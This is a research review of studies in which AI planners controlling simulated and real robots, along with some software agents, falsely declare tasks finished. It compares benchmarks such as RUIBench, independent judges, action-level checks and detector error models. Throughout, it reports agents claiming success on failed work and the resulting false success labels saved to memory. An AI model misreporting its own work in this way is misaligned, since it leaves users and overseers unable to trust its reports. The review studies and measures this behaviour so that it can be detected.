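*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* tests ten models on the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases. In eight of these cases, the model must guide a simulated body to a seat and sit down. None of the models succeeded in any of the eight. Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 cm of the target and issued a "sit" command in seven, and GPT-6 Astra did so in five.

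In one case involving a couch, Gemini issued the command to sit in round 43, then declared itself seated and stopped in round 44. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash issued the command in round 68, took another observation, and then made the same false claim. Both treated attempting the action as completing it. The simulator's check does not show which condition for sitting was unmet. No model ever sat down successfully, so these cases cannot show whether the models would have recognised a real success. They also do not show how often the error occurs.

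Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) do count false claims in *From Reasoning to Action*. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning effort in 1,800 episodes of LIBERO-10, another name for LIBERO-Long, and 1,400 episodes failed. Models gave up in 681 of the failures and declared the task done in 287, which is 21% of the failures and 16% of all episodes. In one of the 287, Claude Opus 5.5 put tomato sauce and ketchup in a basket when the task called for tomato sauce and alphabet soup. Choosing the wrong object can evidently still lead to a false claim, even if it is uncommon in RoboARCade.

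The simulator ends an episode as soon as the goal state appears, so every "done" in this experiment is false. The resulting 100% false-claim rate can't be used to judge how far to trust a model. Espinola and colleagues also don't break the claims down by model. GPT-6 Luna, which solved nothing, used fewer than nine calls per episode at low effort, and a weak model that stops this early could account for many of the 287 false claims.

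Some of the claims may also have been false because of a requirement that the model could not have known. In tests of Claude Code with Opus 5 on three robot benchmarks, *OpenRUA* (2026) attributed 79 failed episodes to a success criterion that the instruction did not state, including 42 on LIBERO-PRO, a variant of the LIBERO tasks. The same problem could affect RoboARCade, which also hides its exact criteria, but it would not excuse a claim about a part that the robot never put in place.

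*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for models from Anthropic and other companies, but no rate of false claims. The best model completed 5.5% of LIBERO tasks when directly controlling a simulated arm. In trials with a real four-legged robot, models made similar misjudgements. When told to walk the robot to within a metre of a table, they most often failed by stopping short. Some older models claimed to be getting closer while the robot moved away. On a loop around an office, models sometimes concluded that the robot had entered a corridor when it had not, and ordered the next turn too soon.

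One of RoboARCade's simulated tests comes close to measuring whether a model wrongly declares a subtask finished. The model tells the robot to turn, then must notice from the next camera image that the robot has not turned far enough and correct the error. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on this test, but the score combines noticing the error with correcting it.

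## RUIBench: declaring success when the camera shows failure

When a planner wrongly declares a task done, its camera images may not have shown the failure, or the planner may have overlooked it. In November 2026, Bai and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested which had happened. They took the last camera images each planner received before declaring a task done and showed them to a model that had taken no part in the episode.

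### Thirty tasks and thirteen interfaces

RUIBench mainly compares interfaces, the ways a planner can command a robot to move. There are six kinds of command: joint angles, a shift relative to the gripper's current position, steps of fixed size, an absolute gripper pose, a point in a camera image, and named skills such as "pick" and "place". The planner can issue commands one at a time or combine them in a Python program, which makes twelve interfaces. A thirteenth lets the planner choose freely among all of them.

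The 30 simulated tasks include the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance, hitting toy moles before they retract, and seating a graphics card in its slot. Some tasks also have rules that the robot must obey as it works. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi must be legal, and in a treasure hunt the robot may lift only one of four shells.

The two main planners are Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Each attempted every task five times with every interface, for 1,950 episodes per planner. An episode ends when the planner declares the task done, gives up, or runs out of turns or time. A program then scores the outcome from the recorded positions of the objects.

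### How often "done" was false

The figures on completion claims come from only one of the five attempts at each task, or 390 episodes per planner. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 390 | 390 |
| Succeeded | 273 | 280 |
| Failed | 117 | 110 |
| Ended in a completion claim | 369 | 358 |
| False claims | 96 | 78 |
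| False claims as a share of all claims | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| False claims as a share of failed episodes | 82.1% | 70.9% |

Both planners declared success every time they succeeded, so the results show no missed completions. However, a planner that reached the goal, kept going and undid its work would count as a failure.

A user therefore learns little from the claims. A planner that always declared success would have made false claims in 30% of episodes at Claude Code's success rate and 28% at Codex's. The actual rates were only 4 and 6 points lower. The planners may have recognised even fewer failures than the table suggests, because some episodes that failed without a claim of success may have run out of turns or time.

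The same models falsely declared success in a smaller share of their failures on other benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra did so in 71% of its failures on RUIBench, compared with 24% in *ICLWorld* and 15% in the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 82% of its failures on RUIBench and 56% in *ICLWorld*.

Differences in how an episode can end may explain part of the gap. In the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, the "done" call has a separate true-or-false field for success, so a planner can stop and report failure in the same call. Even so, the older Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of 38 failures with one piece of control software and 11 of 41 with another. The tasks matter too. Both models failed about three quarters of their robot runs in *ICLWorld*, and an attempt that has gone badly wrong is probably easier to recognise as a failure than a near miss. None of these experiments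 varies how an episode can end while keeping the tasks the same.

### The same pictures, a fresh judge

The judge in the central test was GPT-6 Astra, the model that also runs Codex, with an empty context. For an episode that ended with the planner claiming success, the judge received the task instruction, any hint, and the last images the planner had received from every camera. It did not receive the planner's history or closing message. It had to decide whether the episode had succeeded or failed and give a reason.

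A judge that rejected every claim would catch all the false ones, so its accuracy on true completions matters as much. Bai and colleagues kept 23 tasks on which the judge could recognise success. On these, it confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. They excluded six tasks, such as playing a tune or identifying an acid, whose outcomes are hard to see in a final image, because the judge rejected many true completions of them. They also excluded folding a T-shirt, which neither planner managed in these runs. Because they selected tasks partly by how well the judge did, it would probably reject a larger share of true completions on tasks chosen in advance.

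The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims on the 23 tasks and 80.9% of Codex's. Its balanced accuracy on the claimed episodes was about 0.83 for Claude Code and 0.90 for Codex. The planners scored 0.50 because they had answered "done" in every one of these episodes.

For most of the false claims that the judge recognised, the planner had not requested another look at the scene (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). The planners still had a recent view, because the software sends new images from all cameras after every reply that moves an arm. Bai and colleagues give no matching figure for true claims. If planners skip the extra look just as often when they are right, skipping it does little to explain why they are wrong.

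The percentages are consistent with 47 false claims by each planner on the 23 tasks, of which the judge recognised 33 for Claude Code and 38 for Codex. If those counts are right, the seven tasks left out account for 49 of Claude Code's 96 false claims and 31 of Codex's 78, though they make up less than a quarter of the episodes. The judge would therefore have seen the failure behind about a third of all Claude Code's false claims and half of Codex's. False claims were evidently much more common on the tasks whose outcome is hard to see, so poor visibility may still be an important cause.

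The planner may have been able to recognize false claims that the judge missed. An illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi leaves no trace in the final image, but the planner made the move and could have known it was illegal. The judge also does not appear to have received the demonstration videos. One task is to put to bed the doll named in a video, and a judge that has not seen the video may not know which doll to look for.

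### Why a planner might miss what the judge saw

The evidence is strongest for Codex, because the judge was the same model looking at the same pictures. Codex's underlying model could recognise the failures behind the claims that the judge rejected, so neither missing images nor weak vision fully explains those claims. For Claude Code, the judge was a different model, GPT-6 Astra. The failures were visible to GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Opus 5.5 might have missed some of them even with an empty context.

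Luck is unlikely to explain the Codex result. The test re-examines only claims already known to be false, so a second opinion of the same quality would catch some of them by chance. But a judge that accepted failures as often as Codex did overall would have accepted roughly 70% of these claims. The judge in this test accepted 19%, and it rejected almost no true completions.

Unlike the planner, the judge had no long record of commands and intentions that might bias it toward judging the subtask a success. It also had to answer an explicit question about the outcome, while the planner had to decide whether to keep working. Asking Codex the judge's question in its own conversation, with the same images, would help separate the effects of these differences, as would giving the fresh judge Codex's history. Bai and colleagues report neither test.

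Espinola and colleagues instructed models to declare success only when the latest observation clearly showed the required final state. The models still made false claims, so telling the planner to look carefully does not seem to be enough.

In two published examples, Codex reported the damage itself. One task was to build a chain of dominoes that would topple towards a bell. Codex declared the task done, reporting that it had placed four upright dominoes and that "one blue domino fell during handling". The judge pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain. In a chess task, Codex said it had put the white knight on the captured king's square, but that the knight was lying on its side and it had disturbed two pawns. The judge saw the knight near the edge of the board.

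VIGIL left open whether planners misjudge the scene or declare success just to end the task, and these examples complicate that choice. Codex saw the fallen domino but either did not conclude that the task had failed or considered the result good enough to submit. Its message mentioned the domino, but software that read only the "done" call would have missed it. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

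A judge that uses the same model as the planner may miss the same errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a test in which six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had answered. The odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. GPT-6 Astra caught a larger share of Codex's false claims than of Claude Code's, but the two planners failed in different ways, so this does not rule out the effect. A different model might have caught some of the roughly nine false claims by Codex that the judge accepted.

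### Keeping the planner's report away from the judge

The judge in this test never saw a closing message, so a confident one could not sway it. A study of software agents, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), suggests that this matters. It examined language models that judged whether another agent had finished its work, in simulated customer-service conversations and in tasks in personal apps such as email and payments.

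False claims were common there too. An airline agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Of 1,730 failed conversations, 616 ended with such a claim. In the app tasks, agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, and 75.8% of failed runs with a recorded status were marked "success". That figure covers only the two agent designs that ever reported failure.

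Advani had five models read the customer-service transcripts and rate whether the agent had completed the task. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best score across all judges and prompts was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not raise the best score.

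In 70% to 82% of pairs, the judges also rated a failed conversation that ended in a confident claim as more complete than one that ended in an honest admission. In a broader comparison, Advani reports a gap of 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 between transcripts with confident language and those with admissions of failure. That gap overstates the effect of wording, since about half of the confident transcripts in the test set were real successes and should have scored higher.

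A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the wording. Advani had a model rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to confidently claim success, and left the rest of each transcript unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

Hiding the closing message only partly solves the problem, though. Without it, the best judge improved only from 0.58 to 0.64, and another judge did slightly worse. In the app tasks, agents wrote no closing message, yet no judge scored above 0.54 at telling false successes from honest failures, and the judges tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of success. Both results suggest that a judge needs direct evidence of the end state, because a record of the agent's actions can mislead it even without the agent's own account.

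A much simpler tool, a classifier trained on words and phrases, did better on the customer-service transcripts, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of its flags were false alarms. It had largely learned the wording of each business, and a simpler version's score fell to about 0.69 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

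For robots, inspecting the scene is the nearest equivalent to inspecting the database. The fresh judge's success is consistent with this, but the two studies are not a controlled comparison. Advani used older judges, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Bai and colleagues never tested their judge with the planner's message included. One judge's results on 23 selected tasks also don't establish how accurate outside judges are in general, which is the subject of a separate benchmark, FailBench.

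### Checking each grasp and placement

A less demanding approach is to check each movement as it happens. Bai and colleagues added such checks to the two interfaces with named skills. After a grasp or a placement, software used the robot's state and camera measurements to test whether the action had worked.

The checks agreed with 88.6% of 149 human-verified labels and 94.5% of 524 simulator records. On the human-verified labels, they were much more accurate for grasps (97.3%) than for placements (80.0%, or roughly 15 errors in 75). Placement is usually closer to what the task requires, so the checks were least accurate where false completion claims were most likely.

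The experiment compared three versions on the 30 tasks with both skill interfaces. The first had no check, the second had software that reported failed actions to the planner, and the third had software that also tried to correct them. The counts are again calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Episodes | Succeeded | Failed | False claims | Share of failures claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
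| No check | 60 | 44 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Report failures | 60 | 44 | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Report and correct | 60 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |

The number of false claims hardly changed, even though the percentages in the last column fall. Compared with no check, reporting led to one fewer false claim and automatic correction to one more. With automatic correction, the share fell only because four more episodes failed. Each task had a single starting arrangement, so differences this small could easily be chance. The experiment gives no good evidence that correction makes things worse or that either version makes a planner's claims much more reliable.

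Only 2 of the 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp. A check can detect that the gripper is empty, but a repeated grasp may also fail if the original problem, such as a wrong estimate of the object's position, remains. Better retries might therefore raise the success rate even if planners judge completion the same way.

Even perfect action-level checks would pass a row of dominoes that stood exactly where the planner ordered but at the wrong spacing.

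### Programs instead of single commands

Changing how often the planner decides had a larger effect. In another comparison, Claude Code used three of the six kinds of command, issuing them one at a time, in fixed sequences without looking in between, or in programs that could observe the scene and react.

| Form | Episodes | Succeeded | Failed | False claims | Share of failures claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
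| One command at a time | 90 | 52 | 38 | 27 | 71.1% |
| Fixed sequence | 90 | 59 | 31 | 24 | 77.4% |
| Program | 90 | 68 | 22 | 19 | 86.4% |

With the programs, Claude Code recognised a smaller share of its failures. But a user would still be better off with them, because far fewer episodes failed, which reduced the number of false claims from 27 to 19. Assuming again that Claude Code claimed all its successes, the share of its claims that were false fell from 34% to 22%.

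The higher share may not reflect poorer judgement either. Failures without a claim fell from 11 to 3. The median episode also shortened from 29 model replies to 14, so fewer planners may have run out of turns or time before they could claim anything. The published figures do not separate episodes that ran out of turns or time from those in which Claude Code gave up.

This comparison, like the one on action-level checks, used one starting arrangement per task. The improvement in success is better supported, because programs also helped Claude Code in the full set of 1,950 episodes, where it succeeded 75.0% of the time with programs and 64.0% with single commands. Codex gained only 2.7 points there, so the advantage does not extend to every planner.

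### On a real arm

Programs lost their advantage on a physical robot. Bai and colleagues ran 650 episodes on a Franka arm, a common research robot, with both planners and all 13 interfaces. They used five of the tasks: toppling dominoes, building a small house, finding a hidden object, playing Simon Says, and fitting blocks through shaped holes.

Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% of its episodes on the real arm, compared with 80.0% on the same five tasks in simulation. Codex's success rate fell from 75.4% in simulation to 56.9% on the arm. Grasps slipped, depth readings were noisy, and the two cameras sometimes placed the same object up to 1.5 cm apart. When Claude Code used programs, its success rate fell from 90.0% in simulation to 36.0% on the arm, slightly below the 42.0% it achieved with single commands.

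For the real trials, Bai and colleagues report the planners' success rates but not how often they made false claims. The lower success rates leave more room for false claims, and programs helped in simulation only by reducing failures. If Claude Code had declared success in the same shares of its failed episodes as in the simulated comparison, it would have made about 55 false claims per 100 real episodes with programs and 41 with single commands. These figures are only illustrative, because the tasks and interfaces differ and the shares could change on a real arm.

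The domino task shows how this can happen. Using single commands, Claude Code took 27 replies to build a chain that toppled into the toy. Using a program on the same layout, it set up the dominoes and ended the episode after five replies. Only one domino fell, and it fell sideways. By stopping early, Claude Code gave up the chance to look at the gaps and move a domino.

A planner that writes a program can still check its work. In another real trial, the toy house collapsed and Claude Code's program rebuilt it, finishing successfully after 10 replies. In a trial where Claude Code could choose its own interface, a beam slid off its supports, so Claude Code moved one support closer and laid the beam again. The planner could see both failures, and a collapsed house or a fallen beam is much harder to mistake for success than a row of upright dominoes with the wrong spacing.

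## What a false claim does to the steps that follow

A false claim at the end of a job leaves the job unfinished, but one in the middle also affects later steps, because the robot carries on as if the subtask were done. *Robo-MLT* (2026), which describes a system for medical laboratory work, warns that a robot that switches to the next subtask too early can begin an operation before its prerequisites are met, for instance by removing a cap too soon. In one task from *RMBench* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that depend on memory, the robot must press a button the right number of times. When the classifier that detects the end of a subtask classified a failed press as complete, the robot finished with too few presses.

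These are single examples. To measure the harm, Hu and colleagues deliberately made a working success detector worse in their study of planners that command VLAs.

### When to hand back control

Hu and colleagues first compared three termination conditions, keeping the rest of the system fixed. The planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the simulated two-armed robot had two minutes per trial. Short tasks needed one placement, long tasks needed two or three (such as putting three cubes into the green cup), and reasoning tasks named objects indirectly, as in "the sourest fruit". Each success rate in the table averages five tasks with 200 trials each.

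| Control returns to the planner | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a success detector answers "yes" | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Every eight seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| After the planner's own time estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |

The planner's own estimate did worst on long tasks, probably because a VLA's movements vary too much to predict how long a command will take. On short tasks the choice made little difference, because there are few commands to sequence.

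The detector received privileged state, so its 57.4% is an optimistic guide to what a detector with only cameras would achieve.

The detector's advantage on long tasks is also uncertain. The eight-second set-up scores 52.4% in most of the study's tables, but what appears to be the same set-up scores 58.2% in the table on memory length. If the higher figure is right, the detector did not improve results on long tasks.

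The timer did surprisingly well for a rule that ignores the outcome. After eight seconds, the planner receives a new image and a text description of the scene, so it can repeat its last command if the banana is still on the table. The timer only triggers a new decision, whereas a "yes" from the detector is a claim that the command succeeded.

### A detector made worse on purpose

Hu and colleagues then introduced errors into the detector's answers with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, separately for false positives and false negatives.

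At a 10% error rate, success rose slightly. At the higher rates, false positives cut success drastically, while false negatives had only a moderate effect. Hu and colleagues think the false message "command completed" made the planner move on to a new command.

A false positive also returns control early, but that alone probably doesn't cause the damage, because shortening the timer's interval generally improved success. The false message is the likelier cause.

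Hu and colleagues point out an important limit of their test. They drew each error independently, so after a wrong "no", the detector would soon have another chance to output "yes". Real errors tend to persist. If the rim of a bowl hides the banana from the camera, it will still hide it a second later, and the robot may keep working on a finished command for a long time. False negatives could therefore do more harm in practice than they did in this test. False positives may persist too, since a view that causes one may cause another when the planner returns to the subtask.

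In a real-robot test of putting fruit on plates of matching colour, the detector had no privileged state. Over five trials, the best version of the system placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, a simple planner with a timer placed 9, and the VLA without a planner placed 3. In one run, the robot misplaced a fruit, and the planner directed it to correct the mistake and finish the task.

The three extra fruits can't be credited to the detector alone, because the best version also used extended reasoning, lessons from earlier episodes and marked object positions, which the simple planner lacked.

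### The arithmetic of a ten-step job

A simple model explains why false positives do more damage than false negatives, and why the damage grows with the length of the job. Suppose each attempt at a subtask succeeds with probability p, and a detector checks the result once. The detector accepts a failed attempt with probability α, the false-positive rate, and rejects a successful one with probability β, the false-negative rate. Suppose also that the robot retries until the detector accepts a result, and that retrying does no harm.

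Each attempt can end in three ways:

- The subtask is done and the detector accepts it, with probability p(1 − β).
- The subtask is not done and the detector accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − p)α.
- The detector rejects the attempt, and the robot starts again from the same position.

The step ends only when the detector accepts. The probability q that an accepted step is truly done is therefore the first probability divided by the sum of the first two:

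q = p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

Suppose each accepted step is truly done with probability q, independently of the others. If the planner never goes back to an accepted step, all n steps are truly done with probability qⁿ. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves an equivalent result for software agents that retry until a checker accepts.

The table applies the model to ten steps with p = 0.8.

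| False-positive rate α | False-negative rate β | q | All ten steps done | Average attempts for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.973 | 76% | 13.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.923 | 45% | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.878 | 27% | 12.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.966 | 70% | 17.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.952 | 61% | 23.8 |
| One unchecked attempt per step | | 0.800 | 11% | 10.0 |

Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of finishing the job from 76% to 27%. The same increase in false negatives leaves it at 61% but adds about ten attempts. This matches the pattern Hu and colleagues found. It also means that a robot whose detector has a high false-positive rate will look faster, because it skips retries it needed.

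False negatives affect q only because each retry in the model starts the subtask afresh. If a finished subtask stays finished during the retry, β drops out of the formula, which becomes q = p / [p + (1 − p)α]. With α at 0.1, the chance of finishing ten steps is then 78% whatever the false-negative rate, and false negatives only make the task take longer.

*Odds Law* (2026) restates the formula in terms of odds, which makes it easier to remember. A "yes" from the detector multiplies the odds that the step is done by (1 − β)/α, where α is the share of unfinished steps it accepts and β is the share of finished steps it rejects. With p = 0.8, the odds start at 4 to 1. If both error rates are 10%, a "yes" multiplies the odds by nine, to 36 to 1. If the detector instead accepts half of all unfinished steps, a "yes" multiplies them by only 1.8. If it is equally likely to accept finished and unfinished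 steps, the factor is 1, and even with unlimited retries the robot's overall success rate is 11%, the same as without a detector.

The same detector is much less trustworthy on a hard step. If the robot succeeds in only one attempt in five, the odds of success start at 1 to 4, and acceptance by a detector with a 10% error rate raises them to 9 to 4. About 31% of accepted steps are then false, compared with 3% before. If one of the ten steps is this hard, the chance of finishing falls from 76% to 54%.

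*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in programming, where a model can keep writing programs until one passes the tests. The model solves the easy problems within a few attempts. On the hard problems that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If such false positives are harmful, further attempts eventually do more harm than good, even when computation is free.

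A success rate of 0.8 per subtask is realistic for current VLAs in simulation. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports that rate for its own VLA and compares its results on 20 household tasks with the success rates predicted by multiplying the per-subtask rates. For tasks with two to four subtasks, the prediction averages 49.6%, while the full system succeeded in 53.8% of episodes and the baseline in 23.1%. For tasks with five to fifteen subtasks, the prediction averages 25.0%, while the full system succeeded in 34.3% and the baseline in 11.4%. Success falls as tasks get longer, but multiplication predicts the rate only roughly.

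### Many checks on one unfinished step

The model allows one check per attempt, but some systems check repeatedly while the robot is still moving. *MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM as a critic that judges the current subtask after every few bursts of movement. Most of these checks happen before the subtask is finished, and each of those could produce a false "done".

An unfinished step survives one check with probability 1 − α. If the checks are independent, it survives m of them with probability (1 − α)^m, so the probability of at least one false "done" is:

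1 − (1 − α)^m

If a detector has a 10% false-positive rate and checks an unfinished step five times, the chance that it accepts the step at least once is 41%, assuming the checks are independent. To keep that chance at 10%, the detector could accept only about 2% of unfinished steps at each check.

False claims would cut subtasks short even for a robot that never fails at carrying them out. Suppose the planner checks each of ten subtasks five times while it is still unfinished, and each check has an independent 10% chance of a false "done". The chance of getting through all 50 checks without a false "done" is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. One response is to check less often. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) warns that false positives could cause cascading failures, and its method checks only the last state before the robot drives elsewhere.

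If the detector in Hu and colleagues' study ran several times per command, a 10% false-positive rate should have interrupted many commands early. Success did not fall, so something must have compensated for most of the interruptions.

### When the planner looks again

The most likely explanation is that the planner corrected these errors when it received a new image. If the detector wrongly reports that the banana is in the bowl, the planner moves on to the pen. At its next decision, it receives an image showing the banana still on the table, along with the original instruction to put both in the bowl. The planner can then tell the robot to move the banana again, after a delay of a few seconds. At higher error rates, these repeated steps would use up the two minutes, and the false messages in the planner's history might influence its decisions more than the image does. Hu and colleagues did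 not count such recoveries in simulation, so this explanation remains an inference from how the system works.

The qⁿ model assumes that the planner never corrects false acceptances. At a false-positive rate of 0.3, if the planner later repaired half of them, its chance of finishing ten steps would rise from 45% to 68%.

In the simplest versions of *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark with up to ten placements per task, a VLM lists the subtasks at the start. The system moves to the next subtask whenever a timer runs out or the gripper opens after holding something, without checking whether the current one is finished, and it never goes back. Between 32.6% and 43.4% of subtasks were lost for this reason. Hu and colleagues also used a timer that didn't check for completion, but their planner chose each command from a new image and could return to an unfinished subtask.

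When a VLM checked each result in *LADDER* and the robot retried failures, the share lost by moving on too early fell to 3.4%. But with the gripper as the trigger, this check raised whole-task success only from 21.7% to 25.0%. The VLA often could not complete a subtask even with repeated attempts, and the robot ran out of time before reaching later ones. The checker may have made this worse, because the same VLM rejected 40.6% of finished subtasks in a separate test. But even a version that read results directly from the simulator did only about 4.5 points better.

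*LADDER* also includes PSP-Agent, a system that uses depth images to check each movement, for example by testing whether a grasped object has left its starting place. Like other action-level checks, these can miss that an object was put in the wrong place. PSP-Agent wrongly marked 16.2% of its subtasks as complete.

A later failure can also expose an earlier false claim. If the robot never picked up a can, its attempt to throw the can away will fail, and a planner that looks for the reason may find the can on the floor. The planner then has to make a new plan, because repeating that step would fail again.

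Liu and colleagues measured how much such replanning helps on four simulated household tasks, with ten trials each. Their full system succeeded in 65% of trials. When the critic could make the robot repeat a subtask but could not trigger a new plan, success fell to 40%. At least one new plan was needed in 39% of the full system's successful trials.

Without the critic, success fell 55 points to 10%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that spread from one step to the next because nothing checked whether a subtask had succeeded. But the critic also triggers retries and new plans, so the drop reflects the loss of all these functions, not just the effect of false claims.

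### Where independence fails

The model assumes that retries are independent, but a robot that cannot reach an object often fails in the same way again. The VLA in *LADDER* completed 85.4% of tasks that had a single subtask. If attempts were independent, it would complete 45% of five-step tasks with one attempt at each subtask, and all of them with perfect checks and unlimited retries. The version with checks read from the simulator completed 11.1%. Correlated failures explain only part of this gap, because longer tasks in *LADDER* have more objects and sometimes more demanding routes, and the robot's time is limited. But in half of all failed episodes, the robot completed no further subtask after the first 28% of the available time, which suggests that many robots were stuck.

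Repeated checks can share errors too. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false-positive rate as a property of each case, because almost every check mistakes some failures for successes. If a detector always accepts the same one failure in ten and always rejects the other nine, its average false-positive rate is 10%. Requiring three "yes" answers in a row would reduce that to 0.1% if the errors were independent, but here it stays at 10%.

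If a detector makes the same error on every check, the formula for repeated checks overestimates the risk. It treats the checks as independent and gives a 41% chance of a false "done" after five, when the chance is still 10%. Checking again also helps less, because a planner using the same detector and the same view will probably get the same wrong answer.

A majority vote can increase the number of false acceptances. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing a check, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a vote over very many checks accepts 60%, because it always accepts the ones that usually pass. The vote can still be worthwhile if it accepts enough additional right answers. If each right answer has a 60% chance of passing a single check, the vote accepts all of them, and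 the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 46% to 53%.

The moments just before and after a subtask is completed are an obvious source of shared errors. *Robo-MLT* notes that a single image of a nearly finished subtask can look almost identical to one of a subtask that has just finished, so its monitor checks a short series of recent observations. In its tests, a window of six observations eliminated premature switches. A window of eight produced 26 late switches because most of the images still showed the preceding movement.

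Retrying a subtask that is already finished can also do harm. In the button task in *RMBench*, the classifier sometimes failed to recognise a successful press, so the robot pressed again, and the job failed because of too many presses. A robot that tries again to place a cup already on the shelf could knock it off.

For software agents, *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds this kind of damage to the model. A checker catches a share c of errors, and the agent repairs a share r of those. The checker also falsely flags a share f of correct steps, and the needless correction breaks a share b of those. A step's success rate then changes from p to p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

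Suppose the checker catches 90% of failures (c = 0.9) and a retry fixes half of those (r = 0.5), but the checker also flags 10% of finished subtasks as unfinished (f = 0.1) and retrying those undoes the work half the time (b = 0.5). Checking would then raise an 80% success rate to 85%, but lower a 95% success rate to 92.5%, because a more reliable robot has more finished work to damage and fewer errors to catch. False negatives therefore do little harm only where a second attempt cannot undo the first.

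### False claims stored as memories

A planner's false claim can also persist after the job ends. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated mobile robot in a two-room house. The models received text descriptions but no images. They could look up nearby objects, drive the robot to named places, and have it pick up or put down objects. Each action returned a message that reported success or explained the failure.

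The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard with three shelves. The second was to swap the mug and the cube. The robot could carry only one object at a time, so the model had to find a temporary place for the mug or the cube. The starting positions were always the same. The swap was harder than the first task, which three of the four models completed every time and Qwen3 Coder completed in 80% of runs.

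| Model | Attempts at the swap | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 320 | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% |

DeepSeek V3.1 judged every trial a success, although 24.5% of its swaps failed (about 75 failures). GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also overestimated their success. Claude Sonnet 4 never failed, so these trials cannot show whether it would report a failure. It rarely did so in VIGIL.

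The simulator supplied the positions of objects as text, so poor vision cannot explain these false claims. But the software kept no record of what had moved, so the model had to keep track or ask for another description. The result for DeepSeek may not apply to the full model, because Shaji and colleagues ran a version that they had compressed to about two bits per weight, which can reduce a model's quality.

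Some models refused to start a task because they treated it as already done. Shaji and colleagues repeated the request up to ten times and counted a continued refusal as a failure. Refusals occurred particularly after a model had finished a previous task, and the swap always followed a successful first task. The models may therefore have treated the swap as done because the first task was, although the experiment does not test this. Shaji and colleagues do not say how many failures were refusals, so some of DeepSeek's 75 failures may have involved no attempt.

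At the end of each task, the model wrote a report giving the task, a summary of its actions, and whether it believed it had succeeded. The software saved this report in a searchable memory without checking it. In later runs, the model could look up similar tasks and reuse what had apparently worked, so a failed swap could become an example of how to swap two objects. If every failed swap by DeepSeek left a report claiming success, three randomly chosen memories of the task would include at least one false success 57% of the time.

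The effect on later runs was inconclusive. Shaji and colleagues compared success rates as the memory grew from zero to three earlier runs. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly, while Qwen3 Coder improved slightly on the first task and got slightly worse on the swap. The researchers suspect that wrongly labelled memories caused the decline, but they did not compare them with correctly labelled ones. DeepSeek's small improvement shows that a memory with false labels is not always harmful overall. A failed run may still contain useful details, such as where the robot found the mug.

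The models generally made fewer tool calls when they had memories. Shaji and colleagues count this as a benefit, since a model with the layout in memory needs fewer searches. If some of the omitted calls would have checked the result, skipping them would also make false claims harder to notice.

Stronger evidence of harm comes from software agents. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examined web agents that save lessons from past tasks, with a language model judging which tasks had succeeded. In shopping tasks, 52.9% of the memories labelled as successes came from failed runs when the agent used a Gemini model, and 59.5% when it used a GPT model. The agents referred to their memories an average of 8 to 12 times per task.

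*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested the effect of bad memories more directly, on retail tasks. It selected cases in which the agent's memory supplied a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong, and ran each with and without that lesson. With the lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of 60 runs and succeeded in 40%. Without it, the agent made the error in 30% of runs and succeeded in 55%. Because the cases were selected for misleading memories, the results show what one bad lesson can do, but not how much bad lessons affect a typical memory.

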